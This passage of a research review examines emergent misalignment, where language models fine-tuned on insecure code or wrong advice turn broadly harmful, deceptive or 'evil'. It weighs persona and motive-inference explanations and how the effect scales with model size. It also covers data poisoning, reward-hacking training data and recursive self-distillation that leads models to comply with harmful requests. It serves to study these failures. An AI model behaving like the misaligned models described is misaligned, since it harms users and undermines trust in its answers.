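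Betley and colleagues told the referees that the misaligned behavior doesn't seem directed at any goal, and that it is very hard to discuss these models' goals or motivations meaningfully. In one set of tests, for example, telling the models that they would gain or lose points made no important difference. A model can talk like a villain without adopting a villain's plans, so these experiments are better evidence that the models took on a bad character than that they acquired a bad aim.

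### Why the model learns the broad habit

A persona feature explains how learning one habit could lead a model to pick up others, but a model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice without changing its other behavior. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* investigates why this doesn't usually happen. Experts in a pre-registered survey had not predicted that the misalignment would spread.

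The researchers first showed that models can learn the narrow habit alone. To discourage the model from changing its behavior outside the narrow task, they added a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much one set of predicted probabilities differs from another. With this penalty, models learned the flawed task without becoming generally misaligned.

The researchers then compared this narrow solution with the general one that ordinary fine-tuning finds. The general solution fitted the training data better, and its performance dropped less when they perturbed it. It also influenced the model's predictions for pretraining text more, which suggests that it uses a distinction the model already relies on.

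One plausible reason is that the narrow habit requires the model to recognize medical questions and limit its bad advice to them. A model that gives bad advice about everything doesn't need to make that distinction. If all the training questions are medical, training never penalizes the broader habit.

This explanation mostly answers a different question from whether the model infers a motive. Efficiency explains why training favors a broad solution over a narrow one, but not whether the broad solution represents a malicious author or, for example, a general concept of harmful answers that doesn't involve an author. In the Bayesian terms of the earlier textbook example, a solution that is easy for the model to use is like a hypothesis with a high prior, and a solution that fits the training answers well is like one with a high likelihood. Searching for an efficient solution could therefore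 amount to making an inference about an author, but only if the hypotheses include authors.

Efficiency can also explain the effect of training on innocent requests without reference to motive. If users ask for insecure code, following instructions already explains most of the training data, and general misalignment would add little. However, the models trained on these requests later wrote insecure code for users who had not asked for it, so they had learned more than to follow instructions.

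### Does fine-tuning wear away safety training?

Developers train chatbots to be harmless, and later fine-tuning can undo some of that training. Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that this is all that happens when a model is fine-tuned on insecure code. On this view, the harmful answers come from tendencies the model had before its safety training, so it doesn't need to infer anything to produce them.

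Giordani compared three versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder: the base model, the version trained to follow instructions, and that version after fine-tuning on insecure code. One test measured the probability each model gave to a reply expressing a wish to kill dangerous humans. The instruction-trained model gave it a low probability, while the base and insecure-code models gave it a much higher one and made very similar predictions. When continuing "I wish I could", the instruction-trained model favored words such as "help", while the other two also gave some probability to words such as "control" and "erase".

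Several findings count against the erosion of safety training as a full explanation. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of the same Qwen model, which had no safety training to lose. Because that model answered every question with code, they placed the questions inside the code of a small web application. The base model often gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. In this test, it was even more misaligned than the instruction-trained version. The test's resemblance to the training data may have raised the rates, but many of the harmful answers had nothing to do with security holes.

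Wang and colleagues found the same thing with ordinary questions. They used a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request and had not taught to refuse harmful ones. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% on their measure of misalignment because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After fine-tuning on incorrect advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the normal GPT-4o did after the same fine-tuning.

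Misaligned models also recover too quickly for the erosion of safety training to fully explain their misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then almost eliminated the misalignment by training it on a little over a hundred examples of secure code. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Neither dataset had enough examples to reteach the model its safety training, so the model must have retained most of that training.

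Giordani's second experiment supports the inference-of-motive explanation more than the erosion one. Giordani used the same insecure code with and without the innocent request and measured each example's gradient, the direction in which it would push the model's parameters. Examples with the same kind of request had similar gradients, while those with different kinds had unrelated or opposite gradients, even though the code was the same. Giordani concludes that the model responds to the intent the request implies.

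The opposition may be weaker than it looks, because Giordani subtracted an average from the gradients before comparing them. If that average covered both datasets, subtracting it would have removed what they had in common, so two groups of gradients that pointed mostly in the same direction could appear opposed. The result still shows that the request affects what the model would learn from the code, but almost any change to a prompt could do that.

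### Distance from the training data

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges explanations based on personas. It argues that misalignment spreads to questions the model represents as similar to its training data, and fades as that similarity decreases.

They tested this in 12 combinations of model and flawed dataset, using 822 user questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each question, they recorded the model's internal activity before fine-tuning and measured its distance from the average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, they had GPT-5.4 rate how evil the answers were. Answers tended to be more evil when the question was closer to the training prompts. The average correlation between distance and evil rating was -0.73, where -1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. For models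 without the harmful fine-tuning, it was -0.07.

The correlation of -0.73 overstates how well distance predicts any single answer. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance into groups of up to 20 and correlated the groups' average scores, which hides variation within each group. They also report each model's result from the layer where the correlation was strongest, although it held across many layers. When they reworded the eight standard questions or added random symbols to the end, the answers changed a lot, but distance hardly predicted how.

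Format mattered as well as subject. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the rate of misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. This is hard to explain if only motive matters, since advice that could injure a patient seems just as malicious when written as code. The drop fits the earlier finding that evil number lists had their largest effect on questions in the same format.

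Different flawed datasets may also produce different kinds of misalignment. Researchers can represent a model's shift toward misaligned answers as a direction in its internal activity. The directions from flawed medical and financial advice were similar, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction found in that model reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction found in an insecure-code model raised them to 15.3%. This conflicts with the finding in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that different datasets lead to the same representation. The results may differ because of how similar the datasets are in format.

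To test the persona explanation, Li and colleagues compared insecure-code models with ordinary models told to be evil. The fine-tuned models again showed the strong relationship with distance. The models told to be evil had an average correlation close to zero, so Li and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning simply gives a model an evil persona. But the correlation was -0.66 for one of these models and +0.69 for another. The comparison is also evidence only against a complete switch to a new persona. Fine-tuning could still strengthen a bad character mainly in situations that resemble the training data.

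Distance can't fully explain the results either, because it doesn't account for whether misalignment appears. The secure-code and insecure-code datasets used the same 6,000 requests, so any test question is equally far from the requests in both, yet only the insecure code produced misalignment. Something about the replies must make the model worse, and one possibility is that the model infers a motive from them.

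Distance and inferred motive are competing explanations for the effect of innocent requests. A request for insecure code to use in teaching is unlike an ordinary question, so training on such requests might affect answers to ordinary questions less. Tan and colleagues saw misalignment return when test questions were closer to the training data. Distance therefore predicts that mentioning a cybersecurity class in a test question would increase misalignment, while an inferred innocent motive predicts the opposite. Distance could also partly explain why inoculation prompts work, since they make every training example differ from the test questions. It can't fully explain their effect, because irrelevant prompts also make the examples different but don't prevent misalignment.

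### Honest-looking mistakes

If models respond to apparent motives, deliberate harm should affect them more than honest error. The closest test uses incorrect advice that Wang and colleagues generated in eight areas: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each area, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. An obviously wrong answer might tell people never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong answers were more technical and easier to mistake for good advice.

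Both kinds of wrong answer caused broad misalignment in every area, while the correct answers did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect on average. This difference isn't clear evidence against premise 3. A subtle error is easier to make honestly, but a person who wanted to do harm would also avoid obvious errors, so subtlety could suggest either carelessness or bad intent. The comparison is also flawed because models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more answers that were absurd or satirical, which the researchers counted as incoherent and not as misaligned.

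The data as a whole don't look much like honest mistakes. An adviser who is trying to be right may get any one question wrong, but not all 6,000. In the earlier medical textbook example, a reader judged the author by the pattern of errors across the whole answer key, and here every answer is wrong. GPT-4o was also instructed to write incorrect answers, so the errors were in fact deliberate.

Mixing correct answers with incorrect ones makes the data look more like the work of someone fallible. Wang and colleagues tested such mixtures in datasets of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the data was subtly wrong health advice, but insecure code had to make up 75%. If a model infers motives, it might attribute the errors of a usually correct author to mistakes rather than bad intent, which could explain why some correct data helps. But correct examples also train the model directly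 toward good behavior, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5% bad data, well below the share at which misaligned answers appeared.

Harmless data can also cause misalignment. The third dataset in the inoculation experiments contained only unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos or Soviet housing blocks. Models trained on it became misaligned, while models trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model "perceives" malign intent even here, partly because the prompt about malice prevented the misalignment. But these tastes aren't malicious, so the model is either poor at judging motives or responding to something else, such as an association between odd preferences and unpleasant characters. The earlier result from Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also suggests that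 conflict with what the model would normally say matters at least as much as harm, because wrong but harmless answers caused more misalignment the more strongly the model disbelieved them.

Text written by people is a better source of honest mistakes than text written by GPT-4o, and training on it has weaker effects. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment after training on human-written data only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Premise 3 predicts this if people's errors look honest. However, some of the human datasets that led to misalignment were benign, and human writing differs from GPT-4o's in many ways besides motive, so the comparison can't establish that the effects were weaker because the errors looked honest.

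## Does emergent misalignment grow with model size?

Premise 4 is about the ability to infer motive, which nobody appears to have measured at different model sizes. Researchers have instead measured how misaligned models of different sizes become after training on flawed data. If premises 3 and 4 are both right, larger models should become more misaligned, but that trend could also have other causes.

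If larger models are better at inferring motive, an innocent reason for requesting the insecure code should also reduce misalignment more in larger models than in smaller ones. None of the size comparisons below tested this.

### OpenAI's models

The supplementary notes to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* describe the results on size as "very consistent". After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 was more misaligned than both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4o mini showed almost no emergent misalignment, and the older GPT-3.5 showed very little.

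These models differ in more than size. GPT-4.1 is newer and more capable than GPT-4o, and OpenAI has not published parameter counts for any of these models. Comparing each full model with its mini version comes closest to isolating the effect of size.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, compared GPT-4.1 with its mini version and with the still smaller nano. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, separately, on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers. They then measured misalignment in three ways:

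- They gave the model 320 prompts meant to provoke abuse, stereotypes or harmful advice, and scored the worst of its ten answers to each.
- They asked it to choose between a good and a bad course of action in hypothetical situations.
- They asked it to rate itself on scales such as good or evil.

All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores are worse.

| Measure | Training data | GPT-4.1 | Mini | Nano |
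|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Trivia | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Harmful answers | Insecure code | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Bad choices | Trivia | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Bad choices | Insecure code | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Self-rating | Trivia | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Self-rating | Insecure code | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

On the trivia data, the full model scored worst on all three measures, although nano gave more harmful answers than the larger mini. On insecure code, mini gave the most harmful answers, nano made the most bad choices, and the full model gave itself the worst rating.

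Nano is hard to compare with the full model and mini because Vaugrante and colleagues trained it with a learning-rate multiplier of 0.1 and the other two with a multiplier of 2. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, so nano could have scored low for harmful answers after training on code because each step changed it less. But the full model and mini had the same multiplier, and their order on those scores is the reverse of what Betley and colleagues reported.

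The scoring may explain part of this reversal, because it counts only the worst answer. A model that gives a harmful answer 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of giving at least one in ten attempts, so occasional lapses affect this score much more than they would affect an average. The prompts may also contribute, since they invited bad behavior and most of Betley and colleagues' questions did not.

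### Qwen3 at two sizes

The supplementary notes also cite three studies of open models. Edward Turner and colleagues found that misalignment increased with model size. James Chua and colleagues, and Mia Taylor and colleagues, each found more misalignment in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 than in the 8-billion-parameter version.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives figures from the study by Chua and colleagues. After training on bad medical advice, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was misaligned about 42% of the time, and the smaller one between 0% and 9%. But when Chua and colleagues trained the larger model on insecure code, its misalignment rate was 0%, so the choice of flawed data mattered as much as the fourfold difference in size.

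Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of "reward hacking", in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded. Schreiber and Goldstein describe the resulting misalignment as weak or absent at both model sizes, so the larger model can have been only slightly more misaligned than the smaller one.

### From 4 to 671 billion parameters

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the widest comparison of model sizes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families. Their procedure for the open models had four steps.

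1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on insecure code and another on secure code.
2. Have each copy complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each.
3. Have another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, score every completion for alignment from 0 to 10.
4. Subtract the insecure copy's average score from the secure copy's.

They call the result the alignment delta. A positive delta means that training on insecure code did more damage than training on secure code. Comparing the two corrects for the harm that any fine-tuning can do. They ran the procedure with two random seeds, which determine the random details of training. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant delta (p < 0.05).

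| Model | Parameters (billions) | Delta, seed 1 | Delta, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | +3.06* | +4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | +1.34 | +2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | +1.02* | +1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | +0.11 | +0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | +0.99 | +2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | +0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | +0.34 | +1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | +0.29 | +0.24 |
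| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | +0.07 | no data |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | +0.28 |

GPT-4o had a delta of +2.38. Schreiber and Goldstein treated it as a 200-billion-parameter model, based on an outside estimate. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and delta was 0.67 (p = 0.012), so size accounts for about 45% of the variation. When they measured the share of clearly misaligned completions instead of averaging the scores, the correlation was slightly stronger, at 0.76.

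The effect was uncommon. Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, had a significant positive delta with both seeds, and three others had one with a single seed. In one run, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was significantly better aligned after insecure code than after secure code, which suggests that some of the smaller deltas are noise.

Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the models above 200 billion parameters account for most of the correlation. Among the nine open models with 120 billion parameters or fewer, the deltas in the table correlate with size at only about 0.3, which could easily be chance. The data therefore fit a threshold at least as well as a steady rise, but very few models lie above that threshold, and two of them are versions of the same DeepSeek model.

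The size of the largest open models is also ambiguous. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Schreiber and Goldstein counted all the parameters, reasoning that the inactive ones may still affect what a model learns in fine-tuning. Counting only the active parameters would move these models much closer to the middle of the size range.

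### Medical advice and small models

When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, the correlation between model size and damage rose to 0.90. Size also correlated at 0.72 with the drop in scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

However, all 12 models became significantly misaligned on this data, including the one with 4 billion parameters. This rules out a general threshold of 200 billion parameters for broad misalignment, so any threshold depends on the data.

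This might be because the models differ in what they can recognize. Even a small model probably knows that ignoring a doctor is dangerous, but perhaps only a large one understands that a line of code exposes a user's files.

Schreiber and Goldstein emphasize another explanation, that the medical data is more similar to the test. Several of their test sentences are about safety and harm, so a model that completes them recklessly may be doing almost exactly what it learned in training. This would explain why medical advice affected every model, but not why it affected larger models more. That trend could still arise because larger models infer motive better, or just because they learn the reckless habit more thoroughly.

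Craig Dickson's 2025 study of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters found weak evidence of the opposite trend. Schreiber and Goldstein report that larger models in the study tended to be less misaligned (a correlation of 0.63 in that direction, p = 0.07). The result was not statistically significant, and the study had only about an even chance of detecting a real effect. Misalignment was rare at every size, as it was among the smaller models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on code.

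### No trend from 4 to 70 billion parameters

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relation with size. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 flawed datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. The tests had 3,202 items in all, and the researchers removed any that fell within the subject of the training data. For each behavior, they calculated

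shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model's rate of deceptive answers rises from 20% to 60%, the shift is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5, because the rate rose by half of the most it could have risen. The table gives the average shift over all behaviors and datasets, and the change in the share of coherent answers.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average shift | Change in coherent answers (percentage points) |
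|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 0.217 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.236 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 0.220 | −14.2 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 | 0.565 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 0.001 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 0.079 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 0.197 | −12.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.306 | −11.1 |

The rank correlation between model size and shift is about −0.1, which is effectively zero. This counts against a steady rise up to 70 billion parameters, the size of the largest model, but it can't rule out a rise that begins around 200 billion.

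They also conflict with the within-family results for Qwen3. Chua and colleagues found far more misalignment in the 32-billion-parameter version than in the 8-billion-parameter one, while Domingues and colleagues found slightly less. The results for the two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, were too similar to show a difference. Each figure from Domingues and colleagues averages over 13 datasets, which could hide a size trend for one kind of data. They also trained each model only once per dataset. When Schreiber and Goldstein changed the seed, the delta for some models moved by a full point, which is more than the effect in most of the others.

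Model family and age seem to matter more than size in this range. The two models with the smallest shifts are the most recent releases, and the 14-billion-parameter Ministral shifted almost twice as much as the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The effect of size is hard to isolate when comparing models from different developers, because the models also differ in architecture, pretraining data and how carefully they were trained to be safe. Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison has the same problem, since all the open models above 200 billion parameters in their study come from DeepSeek or Qwen.

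Domingues and colleagues also noticed that insecure code is the only one of their 13 flawed datasets without a control that pairs the same prompts with good answers. Its usual control, the secure-code dataset, shares fewer than 5% of its prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein calculated their deltas from this pair of datasets, so part of each delta could come from the difference in prompts rather than the security holes.

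### Poisoned data and self-distillation

Other studies have found that larger models are easier to corrupt, but in ways that differ from emergent misalignment.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on data that contained a small share of harmful examples. They modeled both deliberate attacks and careless data selection. Larger models learned the harmful behavior faster, even when very little of the data was harmful. This trend is an average over model families, and the 2024 version of the paper reports that Gemma 2 probably shows the opposite trend, with larger versions less susceptible.

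These experiments measured how well models learned the behavior in the harmful examples, not whether that behavior spread to unrelated subjects. A model can learn a harmful habit from a few examples without inferring why someone wrote them, so faster learning is not evidence that a model is better at inferring motives.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studies models that learn from their own output. In self-distillation, one model is both teacher and student. The teacher answers a request with an extra phrase in its prompt, and the student learns to give the same answer without the phrase. In the recursive version, the updated student becomes the next teacher.

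The researchers used 20 harmful requests that the models at first refused or answered safely. In the size comparison, the extra phrase was "Excellent". Over many rounds, most of the models began to comply with harmful requests, including ones outside the training set. The larger the Qwen3 model, the more its compliance rose. The 0.6-billion-parameter version became slightly less compliant, while compliance in the 32-billion-parameter version rose by 64 percentage points on one benchmark and 65 on another. This is partly because the smaller models complied more often before training, so their compliance had less room to rise.

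This is the smoothest size trend described here, and it doesn't involve a malicious author. The first answers are safe, the added phrase is harmless, and the model produces all of its own training text. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to whatever is in their prompts, so the extra phrase changes their answers more and each round of training amplifies the change. The tests measured compliance with harmful requests, which is closer to jailbreaking than to emergent misalignment. The result is still a reason for caution about premise 4, because it shows that a harmful effect of fine-tuning can grow steadily with model size even when the training text contains no bad motive to infer.

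### How much each model learned

Faster learning could also make emergent misalignment vary with model size. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that, in most cases, misalignment rose as training loss fell. Training loss measures how poorly a model predicts its training answers. The paper also tested different schedules for changing the learning rate during training, but none gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower loss.

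If a large model learns more than a small one from the same number of examples, it may become more misaligned for that reason alone. To compare them fairly, researchers would need to stop training each model at the same level of skill on the flawed task. Loss is not an ideal measure of that skill because larger models usually start with a lower loss.

The learning rate affects how much a model learns, and no way of choosing it is neutral between model sizes. Schreiber and Goldstein set a different rate for each model, so the rate may have varied along with size. Domingues and colleagues used one rate for all eight models, which may have suited some sizes better than others. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, its delta fell from 2.38 to 0.56, though the model kept almost all of its skill at writing insecure code. That drop is larger than most of the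 differences in delta between model sizes in their table.

Adapters raise a similar problem. Researchers usually fine-tune large models by training an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and leaving the original ones fixed. In LoRA, the most common method, an adapter of rank *r* adds 2*dr* parameters to a *d* × *d* matrix, which has *d*² parameters, so the adapter is 2*r*/*d* of the matrix's size. Schreiber and Goldstein used rank 32 for every model, as did Domingues and colleagues. That adds about 1.6% to a matrix with 4,096 columns but only 0.4% to one with 16,384. The fixed rank could limit what larger models learn, or it could make little difference if they need smaller changes to learn the same task.

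Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed on any dataset, which is the clearest sign that adapters matter. Domingues and colleagues suspect that the model's design is responsible. Only 16 of its 64 layers use standard attention, and the adapter did not change the corresponding part of the other 48. The model may therefore look robust only because this kind of fine-tuning affects it less.

### Starting alignment and safety training

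Larger models might also have more good behavior to lose. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned at the start had larger drops in score after training on insecure code (r = −0.60). The relation was just as strong after they controlled for size. They suggest this fits the view that fine-tuning wears away existing alignment.

The secure-code control weakens this reading. Starting alignment did not predict the *delta*, the extra damage from insecure code compared with secure code (r = −0.15, p = 0.50). Well-aligned models seem to lose more alignment from fine-tuning in general, and insecure code adds roughly the same amount of damage regardless of where they started. Part of the pattern is also arithmetic, since a model with a higher starting score can lose more points. Starting alignment therefore doesn't explain why larger models had larger deltas.

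The amount of safety training could still matter in ways that a starting score doesn't capture. Comparisons of base models with instruction-trained versions give mixed results. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 had about half the average delta of the instruction-trained version, but at 30 billion parameters, the base version of Qwen3 had the larger delta. Llama-3.1-70B averaged about +1.5, while the instruction-trained Llama-3.3-70B averaged almost exactly zero, though they also differ in version. The effect of this later training can be as large as that of a tenfold difference in size.

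### Incoherent answers

Fine-tuning can also make models less coherent, and this seems to happen more to small ones. Domingues and colleagues found that all four models with 14 billion parameters or fewer lost more coherence than any of the four larger ones. Misalignment rates normally exclude incoherent answers, so the rates for small models are based on a smaller and possibly unrepresentative part of their output. If the excluded answers would have been harmful, small models look safer than they are.

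The opposite error is also possible. A small model might tell a user that it is safe to push a metal rod into an electrical socket because it no longer gives reliable facts, not because its values have changed. Domingues and colleagues tested general ability separately to check for this. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 percentage points, so some of its very high shift may reflect lost competence. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much but had only a moderate shift.

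The standard for coherence also varies between experiments. Betley and colleagues discarded answers that scored below 50 out of 100, but raised the cut-off to 95 for base models. Misalignment rates calculated with different cut-offs are hard to compare.

### Judges and questions

Nearly all of these measurements rely on a language model to judge the answers, and judges agree only moderately. Li and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.4, with human ratings of 200 answers and found a correlation of about 0.6. GPT-5.4 agreed with other leading models to about the same degree. Schreiber and Goldstein also found a correlation of 0.6 between their two judges, but GPT-4.1-mini gave a score of 0 or 10 to 81% of completions, compared with 39% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The share of answers below a fixed score would therefore depend on the judge.

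Random disagreement of this kind tends to hide a size trend rather than create one. A judge could create a false trend only if its errors varied with model size, for example if it rated the clumsy wording of small models as malicious or missed subtle harm in the fluent answers of large ones. Domingues and colleagues used two judges from different families to reduce this risk, but any bias the judges shared would remain.

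The choice of questions can have a larger effect. Training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across their eight models on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues made standard, but the same models became noticeably more likely to discriminate, with a shift of 0.18. Some of the small models that earlier studies recorded as unaffected may have changed in ways those eight questions don't detect.

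## Does one capacity produce both effects?

Even if larger models gained more from weak labels and also became more misaligned after training on harmful data, the two trends could have different causes. The shared-capacity claim is that one ability, which grows with model size, produces both effects. Supporting this claim requires evidence that the model does the same thing with flawed data in both cases.

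### The case for a shared capacity

Both effects seem to require the model to recognize that its training data is flawed. A student that can't tell wrong labels from right ones has no basis for departing from the wrong ones. Likewise, a model that can't detect the security holes in the programs it is trained on learns only to write code.

In both effects, the model also goes beyond its training examples. The student contradicts some of its labels, and the misaligned model gives opinions about humanity after fine-tuning only on code. The fine-tuning data alone can't explain either result, so the rest presumably comes from pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that the gain from weak labels depends on pretraining. In its theoretical model, a strong student without pretraining gets trapped by random noise and fails to learn from its supervisor.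 In tests on hundreds of language model checkpoints, the gain appeared in a distinct transition during pretraining.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* makes a similar argument about misalignment. In reinforcement learning, a grader's score carries far less information than a full written answer, yet rewarding a model for wrong answers was enough to make it broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

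The role-inference argument gives another reason size might matter. On this view, a model learns what good behavior looks like. When fine-tuning examples contradict this, it infers that it should play a different role, and it then plays that role on other subjects too. Larger models should detect such contradictions more easily. They may also represent good and bad roles more distinctly, so that a smaller change switches them from one to the other. The same ability to detect contradictions would help a larger student recognize when a weak label conflicts with what it has already learned.

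If conflict with safety training triggers the new role, models with more safety training should be more susceptible. But Wang and colleagues found no such difference after supervised fine-tuning on wrong advice, and after reinforcement learning, models without safety training were substantially more misaligned than models with it. These results don't refute role inference, because a conflict with what a model learned about good behavior in pretraining could still trigger the new role, but safety training doesn't seem to be what makes models vulnerable.

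All of this evidence can be explained without a shared ability to infer intent. A model needs medical knowledge to notice a bad medical answer, however it then responds. Weak-to-strong generalization and emergent misalignment could both depend on such knowledge and have nothing else in common.

### Opposite responses to the same kind of flaw

The main objection to a shared capacity is that the two effects involve opposite responses to flawed data. A successful weak-to-strong student disregards the wrong labels and relies on what it had already learned, while an emergently misaligned model learns from the flawed data and loses its good behavior. If larger models are better at discounting errors, they should also be better at resisting bad data.

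Suppose we treat the source of the insecure code as a weak supervisor that writes secure code 0% of the time, and set the strong ceiling at 100%. The fine-tuned GPT-4o, the best-known example of emergent misalignment, wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new tasks, so its PGR would be below 0.2, which is poor weak-to-strong generalization.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because every example in the insecure-code dataset was flawed. A weak supervisor is usually right, so a student can match most of its labels by doing the task properly, whereas a model trained only on insecure code can't match any of its examples by writing secure code.

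But the error rates in the two kinds of experiment can overlap. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when 25% of health answers were wrong, and a weak supervisor could easily make that many mistakes. The weak-to-strong experiments didn't test their students for broad misalignment, and the misalignment experiments didn't measure PGR. So a student that outperforms its supervisor might also be slightly misaligned, and a model trained on partly bad advice might be more accurate than its data.

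The two responses may also differ less inside the model than in its output. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that models trained on wrong answers gave similarly wrong answers to new questions, but still favored the true answers when choosing between options. Burns and colleagues found that a classifier reading the internal activations of a student trained on a weaker model's labels was more accurate than the student's own output. In both cases, the model had information about the correct answers that its output didn't reflect. A defender of the shared-capacity claim can therefore argue that both effects involve this information, and that something else determines whether it affects the model's answers.

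### Incompetence and malice

The defender replies that this other factor is apparent intent, and that models discount flaws that look like incompetence but adopt flaws that look deliberate. The ability to infer the intent behind flawed data would then produce both effects.

Some evidence supports the second half of the reply. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compared training on advice written in a particular character with training on advice that was merely incorrect. The in-character advice caused stronger misalignment that transferred more widely, with no loss of general ability. According to the paper, character may not be the only thing the model picks up from such data.

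The finding that misalignment rises as the training answers become more wrong is harder to interpret, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues graded how wrong the answers were, not how deliberate they seemed. For a mathematics problem whose answer is 108, their mildly wrong solution slips in the final multiplication and reaches 110, while their severely wrong one misreads two of the figures in the question and reaches 240. The first looks more like an honest mistake, so the result could support the reply. But their mildest wrong answer about the Eiffel Tower puts it in Madrid, and their most severe, which looks more like a joke than malice, has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

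Another of their experiments comes closer to separating sincere errors from lies. They chose 12 facts that the model strongly preferred to the false alternatives and made two false datasets for each fact.

- For the *instructed* dataset, they told a model to answer as if the false version were true and never to acknowledge that it was false.
- For the *immersive* dataset, they described a world in which the false version was true, along with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this version to be true.

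They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so the training data contained only questions and answers. The instructed dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Neither kind of dataset looked dangerous, and a safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any dataset.

A person might read the instructed answers as lies and the immersive ones as sincere, which would fit the reply. But the models came to believe the sincere-looking falsehoods more deeply, according to a probe that estimates from internal activity whether a model represents a statement as true. A good weak-to-strong student would instead discount its supervisor's honest mistakes.

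The results better fit the simpler rule that a model becomes misaligned when training makes it assert what it doesn't believe. Among models trained on instructed datasets, the correlation between misalignment and remaining belief in the true fact was 0.96 on one set of test questions. Belief doesn't explain everything, because misalignment rose less steeply with remaining belief among models trained on immersive datasets. Apparent motive could account for that difference, but the original model associated both kinds of dataset about equally with eight traits, including evil and dishonesty.

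The reply also has to explain why a model would correct an incompetent author's mistakes instead of learning to act like that author. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) says that the personas models learn from their training content might include "careless or misleading" ones. If so, training on honest-looking mistakes could strengthen a careless persona, just as training on sabotage strengthens a malicious one.

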